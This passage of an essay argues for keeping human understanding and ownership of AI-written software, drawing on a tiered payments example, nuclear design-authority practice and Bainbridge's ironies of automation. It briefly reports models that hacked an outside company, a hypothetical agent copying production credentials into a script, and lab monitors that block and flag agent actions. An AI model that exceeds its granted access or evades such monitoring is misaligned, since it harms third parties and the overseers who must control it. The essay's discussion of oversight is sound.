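When a fault is likely to stay hidden, somebody has to understand that part of the system well enough to look for the fault. If a change breaks the login page, customers complain within minutes. But if a change lets former employees keep their access, nobody may notice for a year, and by then the firm will have built other things on top of it.

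How well people must understand code depends partly on how long it will last. Code that survives for years has to change many times, often after the people who directed its development have left. Tavantzis and colleagues report a practitioner's argument that people can understand disposable prototypes less deeply than software that needs long maintenance. That seems right for prototypes, but a short life is a poor reason to accept a shallower understanding of code that can do lasting damage while it runs.

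A sensible rule is to base the depth of understanding on how severe the damage could be, rather than on an average of these answers. People should understand a part more deeply if the damage would be permanent or slow to appear, or if the part will be in use for a long time. A short period of use justifies less understanding only when the other answers are reassuring.

One of the articles in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues names four areas that need particularly strong human ownership: authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations. A single article doesn't establish what most teams do, but the list makes sense under the four questions. Mistakes with payments cost people money, deletion may be impossible to undo, and a flaw in authentication can stay hidden until an intruder finds it. A migration may run only once, but it changes the structure of stored data, and every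 later version of the system has to work with the result.

### A payments company with three tiers

Consider an invented company that handles card payments for small shops. Its AI agents change 200,000 lines of code a week. The company has sorted its software into three tiers and chosen a depth for each:

| Tier | Parts | Share of changes | Lines changed a week | Depth required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
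| 1 | Ledger and authentication | 10% | 20,000 | Full |
| 2 | Customer-facing logic | 25% | 50,000 | Structural |
| 3 | Internal tools | 65% | 130,000 | Behavioural |

The ledger records what the company owes each shop. If an agent's change rounds every refund a penny the wrong way, the tests may pass and no shop may notice for months, while the company pays out the wrong sums every night. Authentication controls who can log in and what they can do, and a flaw in it could expose every account. The company also expects to keep both parts for many years. It therefore requires full understanding of tier 1, so that someone can explain why each rule is there before an agent changes it.

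That is a lot to ask for 20,000 lines a week. If the reviewers can't keep up, the company has to slow its agents down or move out of tier 1 any code that doesn't affect balances or access. Lowering the ledger's tier because there are too few reviewers would defeat the purpose. The company also can't just rely on the agents' own tests unless it has shown that the results are trustworthy, as aviation engineers do for their tools through tool qualification.

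Tier 2 covers the checkout pages, receipts and refund forms. Nearly everything at this company involves payments, so the practitioner's list is too coarse, and the company separates code that records money from code that requests payment. Customers notice most faults in tier 2 quickly, and engineers can usually restore the previous version. The serious risks are where this code interacts with the ledger. An engineer may not need to know why an agent chose the checkout page's layout, but she must know that a customer who presses "pay" twice should be charged once, and what happens if the ledger doesn't respond.

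Tier 3 contains sales dashboards, test-data generators and scripts for support staff. When one fails, an employee usually loses an afternoon, and the company can have an agent write a replacement. Behavioural understanding is enough for these tools. DO-178C sets no objectives at level E, but the company still requires this much because people have to know what a tool does before they can recognise its mistakes or turn it off.

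The company makes one exception to the tiers by requiring full understanding of any migration or bulk deletion of live data, wherever the code is. For example, a mistake in a script that removes old customer preferences could be permanent, even though the script may look like tier 2 work.

### How grading fails

Suppose an employee asks an agent for a script that deletes old test accounts. The company puts the script in tier 3 because it is an internal tool. To make it work, the agent copies settings from another program, including credentials that can delete accounts in the live database. One night the script misclassifies the accounts of four hundred real shops as test accounts and deletes them. The employee knew what the script was for, which is all tier 3 required, but she didn't know it could access the live accounts.

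The company graded the script by its purpose, but should have graded it by the worst thing it could do with its access. The easiest remedy is to remove that access. If the script can reach only the test database, the low grade becomes reasonable and nobody needs to study the code more closely. A tool that needs production credentials belongs in a higher tier, however short or dull it is.

Grading each part alone also misses how parts depend on one another. Suppose a tier 3 report lists the fee for each type of card. An agent working on the checkout, for convenience, has it read the fees from the report, and the ledger records whatever fee the checkout sends. Months later, another agent rounds the figures in the report to make them easier to read. This would be harmless if the report were only for reading, but the ledger now charges thousands of shops the wrong fee. The people who fully understand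 the ledger may never have heard of the report.

In safety engineering, a hardware protective channel that depends on several devices in a row is rated at the level of its weakest device, as Lundteigen explains. By the same reasoning, the payments company shouldn't treat its ledger as a tier 1 part while the ledger accepts fees from a tier 3 report without checking them. The company could move the report and the checkout's fee calculation into tier 1. Or the ledger could calculate the fees itself from an approved list and reject any fee that doesn't match, which would leave much less for people to understand.

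Grades also go out of date. A support tool for giving customers small credits may start in tier 3 with five users and a limit of ten pounds. A year later the company raises the limit, connects the tool to its mobile app and lets customers claim credits without asking anyone. Each step looks minor, so nobody reviews the grade, and the company now pays out large sums through software that its staff understand only as users. A grade can also be wrong from the start, as when Boeing misjudged the hazard of the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

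The process-industry standard that Lundteigen describes requires assessors to return at regular intervals while a safety system is in use, for example every five years. Agents could rewrite most of the payments company's tools many times in that period, so the company would do better to review a part's grade whenever the part gains new access, new users or a new connection to a higher tier. It should also give temporary code an expiry date, after which someone must delete it or grade it again. Somebody outside the team that wants to release a tool should approve any low grade, because that team has an interest in keeping the tool in tier 3.

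## Naming who must hold the knowledge: the design authority

The payments company has decided that someone must fully understand its ledger, but not who. If the rule is only that somebody must know why refunds round as they do, each engineer can assume that a colleague knows. Naming one engineer as responsible would help a little, but she still wouldn't know what she had to learn or have the authority to refuse a change her manager wants by Friday. Nuclear operators have dealt with this problem for decades, because they run complicated plants they often didn't design.

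### Plants that outlast their designers

A nuclear plant runs for forty years or more. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that this is probably longer than the careers of the plant's staff and designers.

*Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), usually known as INSAG-19, explains how an operator can lose knowledge of its plant's design. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote it for senior managers. Different companies design the reactor, the steam generators and the electrical systems. They hand over many documents when the plant opens but keep much of their specialised knowledge, and over the decades some of them change owners or disappear. Meanwhile the operator replaces worn equipment, updates software, raises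 the power output and extends the plant's life, and each change can affect several systems. INSAG-19 warns that an operator without full knowledge of the design will approve modifications, new procedures and even spare parts without understanding how they affect safety.

Airlines have less of this problem. A regulator must approve the manufacturer's aircraft design, and according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*, the original designer always helps respond to a safety finding. Nuclear vendors have no such continuing responsibility for their reactors. INSAG-19 adds that many plants are one of a kind, and their designers may have come together only to build that plant. The operator is then often the only organisation with an overall view of the plant, although it usually lacks much of the detail.

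A firm whose agents write its software is more like the nuclear operator than the airline. The reminder service that brought down the clinics' diaries exists at only one firm, and the company that supplied the AI model does not know about it.

INSAG-19 recommended that every operator set up a design authority as soon as it takes control of a plant. The design authority is the function in an organisation that must hold the knowledge needed to keep a design safe, and it can reject changes to the design. It must also rebuild that knowledge if the organisation loses it.

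### What the British regulator expects

The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses nuclear sites in Britain. Its *Design Authority Capability* (2025), which builds on INSAG-19, describes what inspectors should look for in a site's design authority.

An operator can rarely know every component in detail, so the guide lets it share the work with responsible designers, which are outside organisations with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of part of a design. For example, the company that made the steam generators might accept this duty for them. Unlike an ordinary subcontractor, a responsible designer has to keep its knowledge and skill up to date between jobs, and the operator can inspect it to check that it has.

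The operator must still be an intelligent customer, meaning that it knows enough to judge work done by others. If the steam-generator company calculates that a worn tube can stay in service for five more years, the operator's engineers must understand the result and what it implies for the rest of the plant. The operator can't delegate its responsibility for the whole design, even when it assigns the detailed work to others. Dividing knowledge in this way contributed to the failures involving the RAF's Nimrod aircraft and the Horizon accounting software.

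The design authority must be independent of operations, because the people who run a plant have an interest in keeping it running. Its head reports to the board, directly or through an executive director, so that the board hears an expert view that the operations managers haven't filtered. The design authority can be one department or several, each under an "authorised designer" who knows that part of the plant, as long as its head still oversees the whole.

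The design authority has the final say on proposed design changes, including requests to accept a part that doesn't quite match its specification. It can also recommend that the plant change how it operates, or shut down. Because it can't order a shutdown, ONR asks inspectors to check how the site settles disagreements between the design authority and the operators.

Operations ordinarily owns the safety case, the structured argument that the plant is safe enough for its use. An operations manager therefore can't deflect a hard question by saying that the design authority approved the change. Software firms could usefully copy this arrangement. The head of a product would remain accountable for it, and the design authority would make sure that somebody knew enough to warn her when she was about to make a mistake.

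ONR's list of the knowledge that a design authority needs, at a minimum, begins with "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is". The other entries are:

- the experiments and research behind the design
- the inputs to the design, such as what the plant must do, the safety goals, the standards that apply and the loads it must withstand
- the outputs, such as specifications, operating and safety limits, and the criteria for deciding that a part has failed
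- the calculations that show the design is adequate, with the ability to reproduce them if necessary
- the inspections, tests and acceptance criteria that the designers used to check their work
- the assumptions behind all of this, including how people will operate the plant and what will happen to it over its life
- what experience of running the plant implies for the design

The first item on the list is also one of Naur's three abilities. The list also includes the assumptions and test results that support a reason, because the reason is of limited use without them. The operator doesn't need to hold every calculation itself, since ONR expects it to get that detail through a close relationship with the responsible designer.

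ONR also expects succession plans, especially where only one person has a skill, and arrangements to record key people's informal knowledge. Every site licence requires suitably qualified and experienced persons to perform any duty that may affect safety. They needn't be employees, because contractors working inside the organisation can count towards its core capability.

Neither INSAG-19 nor the British guide compares plants that had a good design authority with plants that didn't, so the case for the arrangement rests on engineering judgement. Plants have certainly lost design knowledge, though. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) traces discoveries of missing design information back to the 1980s. Operators often didn't notice the gaps in daily running and discovered them when they planned a major change, much as Naur said of dead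 programs.

Rebuilding the missing knowledge is expensive. Some operators abandoned or drastically reduced the work because they had tried to cover too much, and the agency warns that a "complete" reconstruction will probably fail. A firm with several years of unexplained AI-written code would do better to start with the code that can do the most harm, or that it is about to change, than to ask an agent to document everything.

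### Which duties an agent can take on

A coding agent can already help with most of a design authority's duties. The table separates that help from the part of each duty that people have to keep.

| Duty | What a coding agent or its vendor can do | What people must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Know why the design is as it is | The agent can write down its reasons when it makes a change, and search them later | Knowing the reasons behind the parts that can do most harm, and checking the agent's reasons against how customers behave |
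| Keep the design records up to date | The agent can do nearly all of the work | Deciding what the records must contain, and sampling them |
| Understand the design as a whole | The agent can trace connections through all the code it can read | Knowing what lies outside the code, such as contracts and customers' habits |
| Retain specialised knowledge under a contract | The vendor could accept this duty, but selling access to a model doesn't create it | Owning the records, and arranging for somebody to know the detail |
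| Allow inspection of its competence | The firm can test the agent on its own system, and the vendor can publish wider results | Choosing the tests, judging the answers and repeating the tests when the model changes |
| Assess proposed changes | The agent can look for side effects, run tests and raise objections | Deciding which objections matter |
| Reject a change or recommend a shutdown | The agent can block a change or stop a service under rules that people set | The authority to refuse, and to overrule the agent |
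| Prepare for the loss of a designer | The vendor can give notice and hand over stored data | Making the plan and rehearsing it |
| Answer for the whole design | Nothing | All of it |

The agent does the work of a responsible designer but has none of the duties. It chooses the structure of the code and works out the details, often very well, but it can't enter into a contract. The agent's vendor can, but the vendor's expertise is in its model, and the vendor has promised to answer requests, not to study the customer's ledger.

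This affects how much the firm has to know. A nuclear operator can manage with an intelligent customer's knowledge of its steam generators because another organisation has a duty to know the rest. If the payments company knows only enough to judge its agents' work, nobody has that duty. It can hire a software consultancy as a responsible designer, under a contract that obliges the consultancy to keep people who understand the ledger and lets the company question them. Otherwise its own staff must hold the detailed knowledge too, at least for tier 1.

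Testing an agent's competence is easier than testing a supplier's. The company can ask a fresh session twenty questions about the ledger, chosen because its engineers already know the answers. A few should be questions that the records don't answer, to test whether the agent admits that it doesn't know.

### When a supplier leaves

ONR expects an operator to plan for the possibility that its responsible designers will disappear, for example through insolvency, a takeover or a merger. In 2026 a takeover put many software developers' access to AI models in doubt, even though no AI vendor was acquired.

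Cursor is a popular coding tool that offered its users models from OpenAI and other companies. SpaceX bought it in August. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, announced that the company intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would obey its terms of service, and the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, eleven weeks, and said Cursor would get no future models in the meantime.

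OpenAI did not cut off access. On 12 November it instead extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that even if OpenAI had gone ahead, developers could have kept using supported models in Cursor by paying for their own access. So the episode is only weak evidence of the danger. Still, a firm that relied on this arrangement spent three months not knowing whether it would last, because two other companies were disputing a purchase it had no part in.

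A firm that loses its agents keeps its code, and another vendor's agent can start reading that code the same afternoon. This makes the loss less serious than losing the only company that understands a steam generator, but the switch is easy partly because the agents retained so little knowledge of the system. The clinic firm lost the reasons for its query when the session ended, and advance notice from the vendor could not have recovered them. When a vendor leaves, a firm can lose whatever it stored with that vendor, such as saved conversations, instructions and settings, along with the benefit of its staff's experience of where that agent tends to go wrong.

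Model retirements are less disruptive but more frequent. Vendors withdraw old models as they release new ones, and they update the models that remain. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build software-engineering agents. They found that a vendor's update could change how an agent plans and uses its tools even when the team had not changed its own code or instructions. A safeguard the team had built around an old model's weakness could become useless, or even limit a stronger model.

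Changing to a new version of a model is like a nuclear plant's responsible designer replacing all its engineers overnight but keeping its name. ONR tells a design authority to take special care over the competence of a responsible designer that didn't produce the original design. A new version didn't write the code that earlier versions wrote, so the company should repeat its twenty questions before letting the new version change the ledger.

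### Whether the AI can hold the theory

All this assumes that people need to hold the knowledge, but some developers would reply that the AI can hold it for them. An agent can read a whole program in minutes, explain any part of it to anyone who asks, and suggest a change that fits the existing structure. It doesn't get bored or resign. If the head of engineering can get an explanation whenever she wants one, it seems wasteful to pay people to remember it.

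Naur's definition gives this view some support, because none of his three abilities requires a brain. If an agent reliably showed all three for the ledger, being a machine would be a poor reason to deny that it had the theory.

As with the reminder query, the hard part is the justification. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. He can ask a colleague why she wrote something in a certain way, but "the model has no way to ask". Better models alone won't solve this, because the missing fact isn't in anything they can read.

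Better records would remove some of it. If the agent that wrote the reminder service had noted that some clinics enter appointments late, a later session could have found the note and given the right answer. A firm that keeps its agents' reasons as carefully as its code has a much stronger claim that its AI holds the theory. The firm still has to check whether the recorded reasons are true. An agent may have guessed about the clinics and recorded the guess as fact, and every later session would repeat it.

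Another interviewee compared distrust of AI-written code to the early distrust of compilers, when programmers wanted to check the machine instructions a compiler produced. Nearly all of them eventually stopped. But a compiler translates decisions that a programmer has already made. The clinic engineer asked for a text the day before each visit and never said what should happen to appointments entered late, so the agent had to decide. The source code of a compiled program would show how it handles late appointments, but her request does not.

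Some teams already behave as if the AI held the theory. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that when his team finds a bug in code that nobody understands, they ask the AI to find and fix the fault, then run the regression tests, which check that the software still does what it did before.

Lyu and colleagues then surveyed 80 people with experience of building such agents, and 53.9% rated handing maintenance back to AI as effective, on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential". This was the lowest rating of the twelve practices in the survey. The highest, 83.8%, was for writing down recurring project knowledge so that agents can use it. Having agents pause and ask a person when they lack some knowledge got 83.5%. These ratings are opinions and do not measure how many repairs worked. The respondents also build agents rather than payment systems, but one would expect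 such people to be unusually willing to trust an agent with repairs.

The practice is weakest in its regression tests. If nobody at the clinic firm knew about the late entries, nobody wrote a test for them, and a harmful repair would pass. For a tier 3 dashboard, that kind of mistake might cost less than the hours needed to understand the code, but for the ledger it would cost more.

One interviewee proposed that a firm keep its specifications, tests and constraints, and regenerate the code for each new version. In the survey, 67.1% rated this effective. People would put their effort into the software's purpose rather than its code, and a firm would lose much less when a model is retired. But the approach requires a more complete specification than most firms manage to write. If the specification for a reminder service omits the late entries, the regenerated service will fail those patients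 just as a careless repair would.

If an agent has excellent records and passes every test the company sets, though, the company may fairly say that the agent holds the theory of that part of the system. The company then has something like an outstanding responsible designer, and may need fewer people who know the code line by line. It still needs an intelligent customer, because the head of engineering has to decide whether to believe an explanation before she acts on it or repeats it to the board. Asking the same model whether its answer is correct is a weak check. She needs people who can compare the answer with something independent, such as a contract, a controlled experiment or a customer's account of what happened. As agents improve, she will probably need fewer such people, and they will probably need to know less. The last reasons the company can safely leave to a machine will be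 those that concern its own promises to customers.

### Where the nuclear model fits software badly

The cost of a design authority is easier to justify at a nuclear plant than for most software. An accident at the plant could harm people over a wide area, and the plant earns enough to pay for a department of specialists. Most software can't do comparable damage, and it is easier to experiment on. An engineer can copy the reminder service, narrow its search and compare the results within hours, but nobody can copy a reactor and remove a pump to see what happens. A software firm can therefore recover by testing some of the knowledge that a nuclear operator has to store, although testing is better at showing how a system behaves than why anyone wanted it to behave that way.

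The rate of change is a harder problem. One interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study said that a week's changes have grown from a few hundred lines to ten or twenty thousand, and that people have started to give up reading them. A design authority that had to approve every change would either stop the work or approve changes without understanding them. ONR already asks for involvement in proportion to the importance of a change, and the payments company's tiers provide a way to do that. But the approach depends on people knowing why the design is as it is, so it fails if the design changes faster than they can learn it. If agents redesign the ledger every month, its design authority's knowledge will always be out of date.

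Small firms have trouble keeping the design authority independent. In a company of five, the person who understands the payment code may also have promised the new feature to a customer. *Design Authority Vs Design Agency*, guidance for nuclear facilities, recommends formal controls between the design authority and the designers even inside one company, but accepts that larger organisations need more procedure than smaller ones. A five-person firm needs someone who is free to refuse, even if it has no separate department or reporting line, and it may have to pay an outside engineer for a day or two each month to fill that role.

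A shop can also buy the dangerous part, such as its ledger, instead of building it. A supplier that sells the same ledger to a thousand shops can afford engineers who know it well, as an aircraft manufacturer can. Agents have made it tempting for each shop to build its own, but a shop that does so becomes the sole operator of a design that nobody else understands. Holding that knowledge may cost the shop more than it saves on the subscription.

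### A smaller version for the payments company

The payments company falls between these extremes. It can't copy all of a nuclear site's arrangements, but it handles enough of other people's money to need the main parts.

A senior engineer heads the design authority. She reports to the chief executive, who may already have legal duties as a senior manager, but she can speak to the board without his permission. The manager who sets release dates has no say over her pay. Under her, one authorised designer is accountable for knowing the ledger and another for knowing authentication, and each has a deputy who could take over immediately. Agents change 20,000 lines of tier 1 code a week, or 1,000 lines per working day for each of these four people. They may well be unable to explain that much, in which case they should refuse the excess.

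**Powers.** The design authority can reject any change to tier 1, any change to what other software sends to the ledger, and any migration or bulk deletion of live data. It leaves the layout of the checkout page and the internal dashboards to the teams that own them. If its head thinks the ledger is paying out the wrong amounts, she can recommend suspending the nightly payments to shops. The chief executive must decide within the hour, and if he keeps the payments running, he must write down why.

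For every important rule in the ledger, the authorised designer keeps a short entry based on ONR's list. The entry on refunds might record that they are rounded in the shop's favour because the company's contract with shops requires it. It would also name the test that checks this and give the largest refund the code can handle. It would note the assumption that every currency has two decimal places, and an incident in which that assumption caused refunds in yen to fail. An agent can draft the entry, but the designer must be able to defend it without the agent's help.

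**Suppliers.** The company keeps its specifications, its agents' instructions and the records of their sessions in its own storage. Every three months it gives another vendor's agent a small ledger task and lets it use only those records. The authorised designer already knows what a good solution looks like. If the new agent proposes something that would break the refund rule, the records are incomplete, and the company has found this out before having to switch vendors. Once a year the designers also repair a fault on a copy of the ledger without an agent and time the repair. They will be slow, but the company will learn how long it could be without a working ledger if a vendor cut off its access on the day payments went wrong.

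## How people and AI agents divide the work

The payments company's designers practise repairing the ledger without an agent once a year. Agents do nearly all the other repairs, so the designers will be out of practice when a real failure depends on them. Operators of automated plants had this problem long before programmers did. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automating a plant can make the remaining human work harder. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to people, who then have to do the difficult tasks without the easy ones that used to keep them in practice.

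### Bainbridge's ironies in a plant and in a software firm

Designers who consider operators unreliable may try to remove them from the plant, but operators still have to cope with the designers' mistakes and everything the designers couldn't automate. Their job can become an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting.

A plant's designer largely settles the division of work when he builds the plant, but a software team can change it later. The payments company could decide tomorrow that a person will write the refund rules by hand. Agents can also do some of the work that automation left to Bainbridge's operators, such as diagnosing faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the machines and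 a little written context. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. If this becomes usual, people will see only the failures the agent can't fix, so their cases will be harder and they will get less practice.

Operators' skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting. After years of watching automatic controls, an expert may perform like the novice when she takes over. She also tends to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

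Programmers don't need such fine timing, but they do need to know how their system behaves. Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by acting on it and seeing the results. She thought people given only classroom teaching would understand little of it and remember less. She also worried automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation wouldn't have. The payments company may be worse off, because its designers may never have written any of the ledger code they answer for. They can still program because they learned before agents did the work, but an engineer who starts her career now may not get the same grounding.

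An operator who takes over also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken at night by a payments outage has no such preparation, whereas an engineer reading a proposed change can take her time. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, but are less effective under time pressure. This irony therefore applies to outages much more than to ordinary development. Even in an outage, a team can often gain time by restoring the previous version, if the damage is reversible.

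An automated plant works most of the time, and the operator's job is to watch it. According to studies Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The half-hour figure probably doesn't apply to code review, because the reviewer has something new to read in every change. But faults may be rare enough that the reviewer stops expecting them. Plant managers had operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and reviewers can similarly approve code without noticing what it does.

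Bainbridge thought that checking the computer's decisions could be "an impossible task" for a different reason. A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better and faster than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that the computer is right. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Code is easier to check because a reviewer can study it slowly and run it on a copy of the system, but checking becomes impossible when there is too much code. Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer use methods and work at a speed that the operator could follow, even if this was technically less efficient. The payments company can do this by limiting how much ledger code its agents change each week and asking for plain rather than clever code.

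Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Suppose an agent corrects small mismatches in the ledger every night. The accounts balance each morning, so nobody notices that the number of corrections rose from three a night in January to three hundred in June. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to watch for unusual changes even while keeping everything steady. Here, the agent should report how many corrections it makes and stop when the number rises.

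Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. Practice is easier with software because engineers can cheaply copy most of a system and break the copy. But if she was right that people retain what they use often, the payments company's annual repair exercise is probably too infrequent.

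Her paper draws on studies of industrial plants and cockpits, so a software firm can't use it to predict how quickly its engineers will lose their skills. But it does give the firm good reason to ask which kinds of practice its agents are taking away. Some staff at AI laboratories already do very little programming by hand.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people wrote less than a fifth of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.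 In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The eightfold increase in code matters for accountability even if productivity rose much less, because an engineer who answers for what she merges now has eight times as much code to understand in the same working hours. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

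According to the article, engineers direct and review Claude's work. They supply the goal, and Claude can usually work out the method. People still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Another Anthropic publication, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

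This division of work may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can apparently correct a fair number of people's mistakes, but these results don't show that they choose better overall.

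In internal discussions, staff described how their work had changed. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on good days nothing they did seemed to matter, but on days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The second remark closely matches Bainbridge's account of an operator who has to take over. It comes from only one person, though the company had little commercial reason to publish it.

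In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude works without people.

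IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July work records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

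Even if the grades are right, they measure who does the work, not what the supervisor understands. Someone supervising work that Claude leads could study every design choice or just glance at the result.

The company's figures on oversight have the same limitation. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to people. This monitoring may be a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but it would probably miss an ordinary design mistake like the clinic firm's query.

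Outsiders have begun to examine these claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR had extensive access to the company and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

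Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI published an update on its own efforts to automate research in early September. OpenAI said in the post that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face.

### A product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes an internal product whose engineers wrote no code by hand. Over five months, agents produced about a million lines, including tests, documentation and release tools. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. The team estimates that building it took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

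The engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria, and check the results. An agent writes each change and revises it until the agents reviewing it approve. People may review a change but don't have to, and the agent often merges its own work. When an agent gets stuck, the engineers look for what it lacked, such as a tool or a written rule, and have an agent add it to the repository.

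The engineers also set firm limits on the design. For example, each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. Automated checks enforce this, but the agents have considerable freedom within each layer. The agents copied weak patterns already in the repository, so poor code kept accumulating, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and set agents to look for violations. A person can review most of the resulting clean-up changes in under a minute, after which the changes merge automatically.

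This arrangement gives people control over the overall shape of the product without requiring them to know much of the code. Even if the seven engineers divided the code equally, each would have more than 140,000 lines to learn. Lopopolo defends the light review by arguing that, with so many changes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." That is reasonable for an internal product whose users can tolerate occasional failures, but it would be a poor rule for the payments company's ledger, where a correction might come after the money was gone.

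Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the design will hold together over several years, and he warns against assuming that the method will work elsewhere without a similar investment. A harness is the set of instructions, tools and checks around an agent. An article on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, comments on Lopopolo's account and describes harnesses as an attempt to make developers' experience explicit. It says they "can only go so far" and should direct human effort to where it matters most.

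Neither company's account explains who owns each part of the software. Anthropic doesn't say whether a component has a named owner after Claude changes it, whether that person must be able to explain the change, or who could reject it. Lopopolo mentions ownership only as one of several things that are hard to check automatically when all the instructions are in one long file, and he doesn't say who approves changes. The engineers at both companies may know who is responsible, but a firm that copies the published methods would have to decide that for itself.

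Laboratories manage the dangers of their models under separate rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An officer who approves a risk decision under those rules has a different job from a component's owner. She might correctly judge a model safe to release without knowing who understands the billing service that charges for it.

### How four practitioners kept ownership

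Programmers who work on their own products can more easily say who the owner is. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines what four well-known programmers of this kind, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger, Mitchell Hashimoto and Simon Willison, wrote in 2025 about using coding agents. Willison later described getting lost in his own projects.

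All four decided what the software was for before they delegated anything, and they made the architectural decisions themselves. They broke the work into pieces small enough to review and decided what would count as evidence that a change worked. Agents wrote code, ran tests and traced how existing programs behaved. They could suggest alternatives but had no authority to choose between them.

The four also agreed that a person remains accountable for the result however much of the work an agent did, but they explained this accountability differently. Ronacher held that accountability can't pass to anyone else just because an AI wrote the code. Willison took it to mean delivering code he had proved to work. Hashimoto exercised it by making the final judgement before release, and Steinberger by looking after the architecture and checking selected parts.

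These ideas require different amounts of knowledge. A person could follow Willison's rule with good tests and still have no idea why the code is written the way it is. Willison's later experience suggests that this can happen even to someone careful. An owner who followed Steinberger's approach would understand the structure well but have gaps in the detail. Ronacher's principle makes people answerable for the code but doesn't specify what they have to know first.

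The researchers then surveyed a wider group in August and September 2026. Among 171 people who used coding agents, most still kept the important judgements for people:

| Task | Human, alone or mainly | About equally | Agent, alone or mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Understanding the domain or an unfamiliar codebase | 49% | 32% | 19% |
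| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

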